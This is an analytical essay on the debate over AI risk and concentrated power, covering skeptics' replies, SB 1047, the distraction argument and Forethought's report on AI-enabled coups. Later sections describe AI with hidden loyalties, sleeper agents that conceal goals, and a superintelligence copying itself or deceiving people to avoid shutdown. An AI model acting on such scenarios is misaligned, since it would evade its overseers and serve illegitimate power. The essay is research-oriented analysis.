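Zuckerberg's word "hysterical" is a charge of paranoia, but the rest of his reply is a skeptical objection, as is Ng's. Both men were responding to the fear of AI takeover, not of power concentration. When a *New York Times* journalist asked Musk for a response, Musk wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

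The skeptics were right about how limited the technology was. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build human-level AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas, and that their systems were "doing pretty badly with language". In July 2017 OpenAI's most impressive system played a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and people could still beat it by playing strangely. Sutskever still predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years, and that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI system, by the end of August. Neither happened, so an outsider would have been sensible to discount such forecasts. But Sutskever also expected convincing chatbots within three years, and ChatGPT appeared a little over five years after that forecast.

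Ng's comparison works best if people can safely wait to deal with a problem until it is close. Overpopulation on Mars would build up slowly and visibly, leaving time to respond. OpenAI's founders could not put off the question of control, because they had to divide the shares and board seats before they could raise the money. But early safeguards may not last. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, less than two years after its founders decided to remain a nonprofit.

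## 2023 and 2024: charges of hysteria, regulatory capture and distraction

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months millions of people who had never thought much about AI were using it. The first of two public warnings came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. No laboratory joined the pause, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis of the debate.

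On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, along with academics, politicians and philanthropists. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, called 2023 the year when extinction risk from AI went mainstream. The British prime minister's office had invoked the risk, and it had appeared in a White House strategy document.

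The March letter had said that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilization "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The May statement did not mention who would control AI, and some of its best-known signatories were tech leaders. The statement drew replies from investors and engineers who opposed regulation, and from researchers who had spent years documenting the harm that existing AI systems do. Both groups feared that power would end up in few hands and thought the warnings made this more likely, though they agreed on little else.

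### Andreessen's charge of paranoia

A week after the May statement, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, replied in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) that the public conversation about AI was "shot through with hysterical fear and paranoia". He later said he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

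Andreessen called the fear a panic because people had also predicted ruin from electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and he thought AI was the latest in the series. He conceded that some technologies had turned out badly, so a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. In hostile margin notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and why Andreessen's source, a website that collects old scares, left those people out. This is a good objection, because a collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false.

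Andreessen explained who was spreading the panic with a comparison that economists draw from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen's Baptists were people who truly believed AI was dangerous. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source developers. He also counted researchers paid to criticize AI as bootleggers.

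He thought the bootleggers usually win. Reformers promised after the 2008 financial crisis that the Dodd-Frank Act would deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he wrote that the same banks had since grown much larger.

So Andreessen accused the executives of hidden motives and the believers of paranoia. He suggested that scientists who build AI exaggerate its dangers to make their own work seem important, and that AI risk had become an apocalyptic cult in the San Francisco Bay Area. But he accepted that attacking people's motives was not enough, and he made two objections that evidence could answer. First, he argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster because evolution has not given it a drive to survive. Second, he argued that the believers had no testable hypothesis and could not say how anyone would know that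 AI was becoming dangerous. Asking for a testable hypothesis is reasonable, and close to Cassam's complaint about self-sealing theories.

Very little of this applies to power concentration. The essay answers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen agreed with the last, but he was thinking of criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he proposed to counter them by enforcing existing laws and building AI defenses. He did not consider that the people who enforce the laws might use AI to escape them.

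His answer on inequality comes closest. He argued that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. Tesla started with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper ones, and in 2023 anyone could already use advanced chatbots for free. This is a serious objection to the idea that the owners of AI will keep its benefits for themselves. But it assumes they mainly want money. An owner who wanted to control a state might do better by keeping the best system private, as in Cotra's example of a company that uses its AI to develop weapons.

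Andreessen also feared concentrated power. He expected AI to become the "control layer for everything in the world", and warned that a "small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" was trying to determine how it would operate. He believed that stopping the spread of AI would require totalitarian oppression, perhaps by a world government that monitored every computer. He feared most that China's Communist Party, which he said viewed AI purely as a means of controlling populations, would achieve global dominance. Andreessen's warning about a coterie is at least as close to Hofstadter's paranoid style as many of the warnings he was attacking.

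Jacobs complained that Andreessen, who would become richer if AI succeeded, questioned everyone's motives except his own. The complaint is fair, but questioning motives doesn't refute anyone's arguments, whether Andreessen's or those of the people he called bootleggers.

### How restricting AI could itself concentrate power

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, developed the fear of a cartel into a fuller argument without calling anyone hysterical. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he favored a government agency to license the most capable AI systems. In July, a group of researchers, many with connections to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for the most advanced models and ways to enforce them, possibly including licensing. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) replied that such rules could create the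 kind of power people should fear most.

Howard began by comparing an AI model to a computer or a pen. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on safe models has to stop the public from using them directly. The public then gets a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while people inside the company keep the full model. Their advantage grows because they can study the model, retrain it and use it to build a better one. If AI became extremely powerful, he thought, the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. The licensing board that decided who got full access could then become the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for regulatory capture.

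Howard also doubted that restrictions would work for long. A model is a collection of numbers that a thief can easily copy, and people who wanted power could get one through bribery or blackmail, or by taking a job at a company that had one. He put the cost of training a model at around $100 million, which many large companies and most governments could afford. Volunteers might also train models by linking their home computers over the internet. To prevent that, governments would have to watch what people did on their own machines.

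Howard preferred to let everyone have powerful models and to regulate how people use them. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the law would punish people who used AI to do harm rather than those who built it. He accepted that some people would misuse open models, but noted that most people are not criminals, and he expected experts with full access to find and counter threats, as they have in computer security.

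Howard's argument and the argument about AI-enabled coups both start from the premise that control of the best AI could give a few people enormous power, and that AI's ability to improve AI could widen their lead. They differ on the remedy. Open models would make it harder for one group to hold a capability that nobody else has. However, running an open model still requires computers, and a company with a hundred times as many chips could run about a hundred times as many copies.

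Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This fits poorly with his own warning about company employees, who could use a powerful model in private without releasing it. Rules about use would have to cover use inside the company, which would bring back some of the supervision he wanted to avoid. He was still warning about insiders in June 2026, when he complained of a "dangerous power imbalance" because Anthropic was using its best model for its own AI research, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026).

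Other critics focused on how licensing would affect politics and competition. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that licensing would give AI companies even more influence over policy, because they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who knew too little about the technology. Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which a firm would need "fleets of lawyers" to compete, Fortune (2023) reported.

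In late October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were carrying out "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if campaigns based on fear succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. Hassabis said publicly that he disagreed with most of this.

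LeCun's accusation had some basis, since Altman had asked for licensing, but it is harder to show that he did so to shut out competitors. Altman had already called for government regulation in early 2015, before he had an AI company to protect, though his motives could have changed by 2023. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had something at stake, because strict licensing could have stopped it from giving away its Llama models.

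### The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislators debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that let people compare these accusations with what the companies did. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors, be able to shut down any copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would not have needed a license, and in August the legislators dropped a plan for a new state office to oversee advanced models.

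LeCun, Andreessen's firm and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill. Many opponents worried that it would discourage open-source AI. A company cannot control what strangers do with a model it has published, so it may decide not to publish if it might be liable for their actions. Advanced AI would then remain with companies that keep their models private, as Howard had predicted. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill and thought its demands were modest.

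OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though one would expect the leading companies to have supported it if they wanted rules that kept out competitors. Anthropic asked for changes and, after the legislature made some of them, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk, who by then owned an AI company, supported the bill. Its $100 million threshold would have exempted almost every startup, though it might have covered one that grew large enough to challenge the leaders.

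This counts against the claim that big AI companies welcome any safety law because it protects them. But companies could still be seeking rules they help to write and resisting the rest. OpenAI said it preferred federal regulation, which could reflect that strategy or an honest wish to avoid fifty different state laws.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Swoboda and colleagues report that he feared it would burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation. He also objected that a law about the largest models would overlook smaller, specialized ones that might be just as disruptive. The fight therefore did little to settle whether regulation spreads power or concentrates it. The bill was mainly meant to prevent disasters, not to limit one person's control over an AI system. Its audits and whistleblower protections might still have helped someone discover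 a model that a company had secretly trained to obey its chief executive.

### The power that companies already had

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues answered the pause letter within days of its release. The letter's first citation was to their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They objected that the signatories had turned attention to imaginary future minds and away from the people and companies responsible for harm today. The harms they listed were worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people".

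They meant market concentration and the influence over ordinary lives that comes with it, not a future coup. In August 2023 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna gave examples in *Scientific American*, including wrongful arrests, growing surveillance and deepfake pornography. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru told a conference in June that talk of AI as an existential threat was a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. She also questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and then began warning of its dangers.

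These critics thought that talking about AI as an independent actor concealed who was responsible. People who discuss what "AI" might do to humanity may forget to ask which company built it, whose data it took and who profits. Writing about the May statement, Lazar and colleagues said that the greatest dangers from technology have historically come from people who use it to accumulate power and wealth, and that the industry leaders who signed were the best placed to do this. A person misusing AI could also do whatever damage a rogue AI might do, probably much sooner.

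Lazar and his colleagues supported this by asking why the industry leaders who signed didn't shut down their data centers at once if they believed that current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. They added that if the leaders thought the danger was further off, other problems were more urgent. This is a good reply to someone who says extinction is imminent, but an executive might reasonably think the danger is some years away and takes years to prevent. He might also think, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015, that a less careful rival would build the technology if he stopped.

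In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a broader explanation, tracing the wish to build AGI to a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time). They argued that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, the movement to build AGI harms marginalized groups, centralizes power, and uses the language of safety to avoid accountability. The theory could help explain why so many people who said they feared AGI went on to build it. But where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true, and someone who rejects both eugenics and longtermism can still worry about one man commanding an army of machines.

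*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the complaint to relations between countries. It argues that concern about human extinction reflects the priorities of wealthy countries in the global North, and can encourage investment while people elsewhere suffer the harms. Its example of an immediate harm is the misinformation that people in Kenya faced even before large language models.

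Despite the quarrel over extinction, critics who focus on AI's present harms agree with researchers who fear AI-enabled coups that the main danger is the people who control AI. The two groups disagree about how powerful the technology will become. Bender has long argued that language models produce plausible text without understanding it, and someone who doubts that AI will do much better has little reason to expect it to replace soldiers and officials.

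### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

The distraction argument spread well beyond these critics. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. A committee of the UK House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

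Some technology executives also used the argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved people's full attention. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticized the focus on doomsday around the time of the British summit. It would be odd for these executives to oppose talk of extinction if it always served AI companies. The warnings a company prefers may depend on its products.

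In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replied to the *Nature* editorial by arguing that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that sensible regulation has to deal with both. He acknowledged that time and money are limited, but thought a very large possible loss deserves attention even when it is unlikely. He also thought *Nature*'s editors had not assembled the expertise needed to dismiss the concern.

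Swoboda and colleagues tried to state the premises of the distraction argument explicitly. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The next step is that if it does these things, it distracts people from the harm AI does now. Risto Uuk, one of the group, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check the group's reasoning for themselves.

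They mainly object that critics have not shown that talk of existential risk causes these effects. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of risk, and it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives have money and access whatever the subject, and they also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. Politicians also acted on current problems. Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other such problems in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

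Even if all four effects were real, people might still pay more attention to present harms, because a warning about one danger can make them more alert to others. Swoboda and his colleagues cite an analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that online interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organizations working on it were still being funded. This evidence is useful but indirect. Interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT, so present harms could have received more attention than before but less than they would have without the warnings. Swoboda and his colleagues accept that there may be some distraction, since the two concerns can call for different measures. For example, someone worried about current harms might want developers to remove bias and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would do little good.

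Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the results. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers divided each sample into four groups. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about immediate harms, and another about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and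 how much they would matter. Not every study included all three ratings.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms would fall. The table shows how these ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a result unlikely to be due to chance.

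| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
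| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those increases is statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 points in the second study fits the distraction argument and narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study, where the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop that large unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. People in all groups also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

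The experiments measured what people thought soon after reading five headlines. They can't show the effect of years of news coverage, and they didn't measure how foundations spend their money or how legislators spend their time. Participants can also give every danger a 10 on a rating scale, but a newspaper editor with one front page or a legislature with a few weeks left in its session has to choose among them. The critics were mostly worried about editors, funders and lawmakers, so they could be right about those groups even if the public is hard to distract.

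Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. These results make it less likely that talk of extinction is crowding out people's other concerns. They also suggest that campaigners for regulation might get more support if they focused on something else, a drawback that the experiments in Zurich would not have detected.

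### Human frailty and the off switch

Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular arguments against worrying about existential risk. They mainly use the term to mean human extinction, so they do not discuss whether a permanent dictatorship would count. Both arguments look different when the danger is a small group of people with obedient AI.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as greed, carelessness and poor judgment. Society already has good reasons to guard against these failings, and if doing so would also prevent an AI catastrophe, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligent machines.

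Swoboda and his colleagues doubt that every AI catastrophe would require human frailty. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly, yet their results could be dangerous when combined. If failing to foresee this counted as a frailty, almost any accident with technology would involve one, and the advice to reduce human frailty would mean very little. They also point out that finding out which frailties matter most may take research into extreme scenarios, and that those same frailties may keep people from overcoming them in time.

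An AI-enabled coup, by contrast, always requires human ambition, so the argument's first premise is true of it, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. Societies usually rely on constitutions, courts and elections to protect them from ambitious leaders, and these work partly because soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders. If AI removed that check, a government that relied on its existing protections would overlook the main change, which is why someone has to study the scenario.

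According to the checkpoints argument, people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decide not to build it, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised people not to build a malevolent and all-powerful computer. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice computers wiping them out and switch the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI could kill many people, though he was more worried about malicious users than about superintelligence.

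In 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in more detail that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive, because it would need them to supply its energy, make its chips and maintain its data centers. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which the researchers said was far from existing, and people could reconsider at many points before reaching one.

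Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would probably fail, because a superintelligence could make money in financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone could switch it off. They have more hope for the decision not to build it, but developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and competition gives them reasons to play down warning signs. They take the failure of the six-month pause as a sign that companies would not stop when much more was at stake. Their reply to the later checkpoints depends heavily on assuming that a superintelligence would be extraordinarily capable, which someone who accepts the checkpoints argument might dispute.

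An AI-enabled coup doesn't need that assumption, because the plotters could be the people at the checkpoints. A president or chief executive using AI to seize power would not want to turn it off, and might be the only person who could. The need for chips and electricity is a better check, because until machines can run the whole economy, even a ruler with a perfectly loyal AI army would depend on engineers, miners and foreign chipmakers, some of whom could refuse to cooperate.

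## 2025: the reports on AI-enabled coups and the replies of online readers

In 2023 and 2024 people argued mostly about extinction, regulation and the harm AI was already doing, and they mentioned only in passing that someone might use AI to seize a government. In April 2025 Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar entirely about that danger. Hadshar's broader profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours came out the same month and was updated in December. With the argument written out, some readers who doubted the danger objected to particular steps in it.

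### Three ways AI could make coups easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI that outperforms top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They acknowledge that this is far beyond the systems of 2025, but think it likely enough within five or ten years to be worth studying. They estimate that if AI software used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of an AI system by 2030.

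Their first risk factor is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of their examples, a country replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations, even if nobody was planning a coup when they were built.

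AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, seeming to serve the public while secretly working for one person. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source, especially if they have already replaced their employees with obedient AI, leaving no human to notice. A chief executive could order these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, until some of them were running military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they can act on it, although 80,000 Hours notes that these goals are so far very basic and easy to detect.

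The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few executives or officials might keep the best AI for themselves, perhaps citing security, and use it to develop weapons, take over existing military systems, or outmaneuver their political opponents. A president with better strategic advice than anyone else would also find it easier to get loyal robots into the army, and a chief executive with better AI researchers could hide an AI system's loyalties more thoroughly.

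In every version, the plotters might need to control only part of the armed forces. Davidson explained why in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP. He drew on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they try to join whichever side will win. Plotters succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won. According to 80,000 Hours, this is how 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Davidson thinks a tenth of a country's military AI systems could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

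That condition matters because the people who design military AI could decide in advance what it should do in a crisis, for example by having most systems protect the elected government. The two African cases also come from countries with a recent history of coups, so they are weak evidence about what ten soldiers or ten robots could do in Washington.

The argument applies whether or not researchers learn to make AI reliably do what people want. If they succeed, someone could build AI that serves only his own goals. If they fail without realizing it, a plotter might seize power with systems that only pretend to be loyal and might later take the country from him.

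### The safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Models that do AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties. Companies should let independent groups test whether their models follow the rules. They should also audit models for hidden loyalties by examining their training data and code, and adopt security that even senior executives cannot get around. Finally, they should share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access.

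The report recommends that governments require all this by law or as a condition of buying AI. They would also buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person directed enough of it to stage a coup. The report advises them not to merge AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

Davidson and his colleagues admit that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may be powerful enough to remove the safeguards first. They reply that one person can't remove some safeguards, such as government oversight of a company, and that others would be harder to abolish once they worked well and had public support. They also think some leaders would consider seizing power only if it looked easy.

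When Gus Docker interviewed Davidson for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he pointed out that government oversight is little help if the plotter runs the government. If AI obeys its user unless the company objects, and obeys the company unless the government objects, the government ends up in control. Davidson replied that a government can set limits without giving orders. A rule that no AI may help anyone break the constitution doesn't allow a president to command the AI, whereas training it to obey him does. He added that many officials would have a say in the limits, and that the companies would notice if the limits were strange. The distinction is sensible in principle, but it is less reassuring if the president chooses the officials and the companies depend on his contracts.

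### Where the 10 percent comes from

In the same interview, Future of Life Institute's *How AI could help overthrow governments with Tom Davidson*, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years was "10% or something". Without AI, he would have put the risk of a coup there at around 2 percent, based on existing political trends. The Cognitive Revolution podcast later rebroadcast the interview, with a transcript, as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

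He gave two main reasons. He expected AI to keep improving quickly, probably faster than before. He also thought that the people most able to carry out a coup faced few restraints, because the US government had no interest in regulating AI companies and the other branches of government were doing a poor job of constraining the president. The figure depends on his own forecast about technology and his opinion of American politics in 2025, and someone who disagreed with either could reasonably arrive at a much lower number.

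Davidson doesn't think the 10 percent risk is spread evenly over the 30 years, which would make it about 0.35 percent a year. He expects a dangerous period that could begin and end within four years, too quickly for voters to intervene through an election. If society came through it with AI systems that maintained the balance of power, he thinks democracy could become safer than it is now. He gave no figure for the next five years. He said he would see no risk over so short a time except that AI might take over AI research, with superintelligence about a year later and a seizure of power about a year after that.

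An estimate like this is hard to refute by waiting, since ten years without a coup would prove little if the necessary technology had not arrived. But Davidson named things people could watch in the meantime, including the gap between the leading AI companies and everyone else, how far armies and governments have automated their work, and whether Congress and the courts can see how companies and the executive use the most dangerous systems. If the gap stayed small and oversight improved, he would have to lower the estimate by his own reasoning.

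### Five objections that Hadshar raised herself

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours also covers risks other than coups. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined. A government that got most of its taxes from AI companies might stop caring what voters wanted. Powerful people might also use AI to keep the public from understanding what was happening.

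The profile acknowledges how uncertain this is and describes the economic routes as "quite speculative". To outgrow the world, for instance, a country would have to start with more than half of the world's output, give up much of its foreign trade and keep its technology from spreading. No country today has more than a quarter of the world's output. The profile calls the idea that a group with vastly superior AI could overpower a country "even more sci-fi" than an automated military coup. It describes interference with public understanding as the least studied of the dangers.

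It then lists five arguments against working on the problem.

One objection is that concentrated power could reduce other risks from AI. A company without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, a single dominant country would have no great rival to fight, and fewer people would be able to use AI to make biological weapons. Hadshar replies that regulation, treaties and technical work could also reduce these risks. The struggle for dominance could make everyone more reckless, and some measures, such as audits for hidden loyalties, help against both coups and AI takeover. She is still unsure whether concentrated power would make the other risks better or worse overall. This is a large concession, because someone who fears AI takeover most might then have a reason to prefer a monopoly.

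Another argument is that life under such a regime might be good. AI could make everybody rich, rulers who could never lose power would have little reason to torture dissidents, and the people who ended up in charge might be competent and well-meaning. Hadshar finds these points plausible but not very convincing. Elsewhere in the profile she says that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that a secure ruler who started out kind would face no consequences if he changed for the worse. The point about torture applies only to repression that serves a purpose, and she notes that rulers may also be cruel out of spite or fanaticism.

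Power might also stay distributed without special effort. AI may never become good enough at persuasion or research to give anyone a decisive lead, or an intelligence explosion may fizzle out. Existing laws may prove adequate, and voters, journalists and politicians will fight to keep the power they have. A plotter might hold back for fear that his own AI would turn on him. Hadshar agrees that extreme concentration is "far from guaranteed" but thinks it likely enough to worry about. Her reply gives no probability, so a reader who thinks the chance is one in a thousand has no estimate to argue against.

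If the pressures toward concentrated power are very strong, trying to stop them may be hopeless. Hadshar answers that nobody yet knows how strong they are, because so few people have studied them. Almost everyone would lose if one small group took control, including most people who are powerful today, so a broad alliance against it should be possible. But the alliance would have to form in time, and she acknowledges that fast progress and deliberate deception could keep people from recognizing their own interests.

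The fifth objection is that efforts to prevent concentrated power could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power. If everyone believes everyone else is plotting, some may try to seize power first. Stronger government control of AI companies could make a coup by a chief executive harder but a coup by a president easier.

Because of this objection, Hadshar advises most people to keep the danger in mind but not to work on it directly for now. For those who do, she suggests tasks that a would-be dictator could not easily exploit, such as audits and transparency rules, rather than detailed accounts of how a coup might work. She also recommends less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile was titled *AI-enabled power grabs*, so she or her editors may have followed this advice.

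The *AI-Enabled Coups* report is harder to defend by this standard, because it includes a section on paths to a coup. Its best defense is that the general idea was already public, and ambitious leaders already understood the appeal of an obedient army. Companies and governments also can't design safeguards against a threat nobody has described.

### What readers said

Both texts drew comments on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. These comments show some readers' opinions but not how common those opinions are, because the commenters were self-selected and both forums attract people who already take dangers from AI seriously.

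Some readers disputed the reports' premises. One, commenting on Forethought's report, asked why companies should ever train a model that simply does whatever it is told, and argued that an AI with some idea of its proper purpose would refuse to make an engineer "god-emperor". Someone replied that this was plausible, and suggested that companies could train internal models that were very useful without being completely obedient. Another commenter worried that giving AI fixed values could be irreversible if the values turned out to be bad. An AI that can refuse its owner reduces the risk of a coup, but increases the risk of an AI takeover if its values are wrong.

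An unusually optimistic reader commenting on *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's announcement on the EA Forum, rejected the premise that concentrated power would be a disaster. The reader argued that people get less satisfaction from each additional thing they own, so a ruler with the resources of whole galaxies would soon run out of selfish uses for them, and even modest altruism would then decide what happened to the rest. This might be true of a ruler who wants possessions, but it is less convincing for one who wants obedience, which he can't get by leaving other people alone.

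Another reader thought the profile had missed the most important economic argument, that AI will greatly increase economies of scale. The reader argued that large organizations are hard to coordinate because their members are different people, and that copies of one AI might not have this problem. Hadshar acknowledged she had not considered this argument but doubted it was right. Many specialized systems might outperform copies of a single one, and identical copies could all fail in the same way. She also argued that economies of scale would lead to extreme concentration only if one group already had much better AI than the others.

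The most detailed exchange was about priorities. A LessWrong commenter supposed that an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of the future's value and that a human dictatorship would destroy 10 percent of it. On that assumption, a coup that also ended the risk of AI takeover would be better than no coup for anyone who put that risk above 10 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, for example, the coup would destroy 10 percent of the future's value but prevent an expected loss of about 20 percent.

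Another commenter objected that a successful coup would suggest an AI takeover was already unlikely. A plotter has to trust his AI completely, so if it hands him the country instead of keeping it, the AI was probably reliable. If the risk of AI takeover in such cases was really 2 percent, the coup would sacrifice 10 percent of the future's value to prevent an expected loss of 2 percent. Someone else doubted this, because a disloyal AI might find a human figurehead useful for a while before discarding him.

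Another reply rejected the idea that reducing the risk of a human coup means raising the risk of AI takeover. It argued that the chance to rule the world gives companies and countries more reason to race, which makes AI takeover more likely. It added that someone plotting a coup would probably train their AI to hide its loyalties from auditors, a skill that a disloyal AI would also need. The reply conceded one exception, a single national AI project, which would probably raise the risk of a human coup while lowering the risk of AI takeover. People who fear different catastrophes could therefore reasonably disagree about such a project.

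On the EA Forum, a commenter who worked for a funding organization thought the risk of concentrated power was at least as great as that of AI takeover and invited people with plans for reducing it to apply for money. Another praised the profile but complained that it omitted the best remedy, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. A reply questioned whether a ban would be enough, because AI well short of superintelligence might already allow dangerous concentrations of power, and governments would then have to stop AI development much sooner. The omission weakens the profile's list of remedies but not its account of the danger. A ban would also give great power to whoever enforced it, especially if governments exempted their own laboratories.

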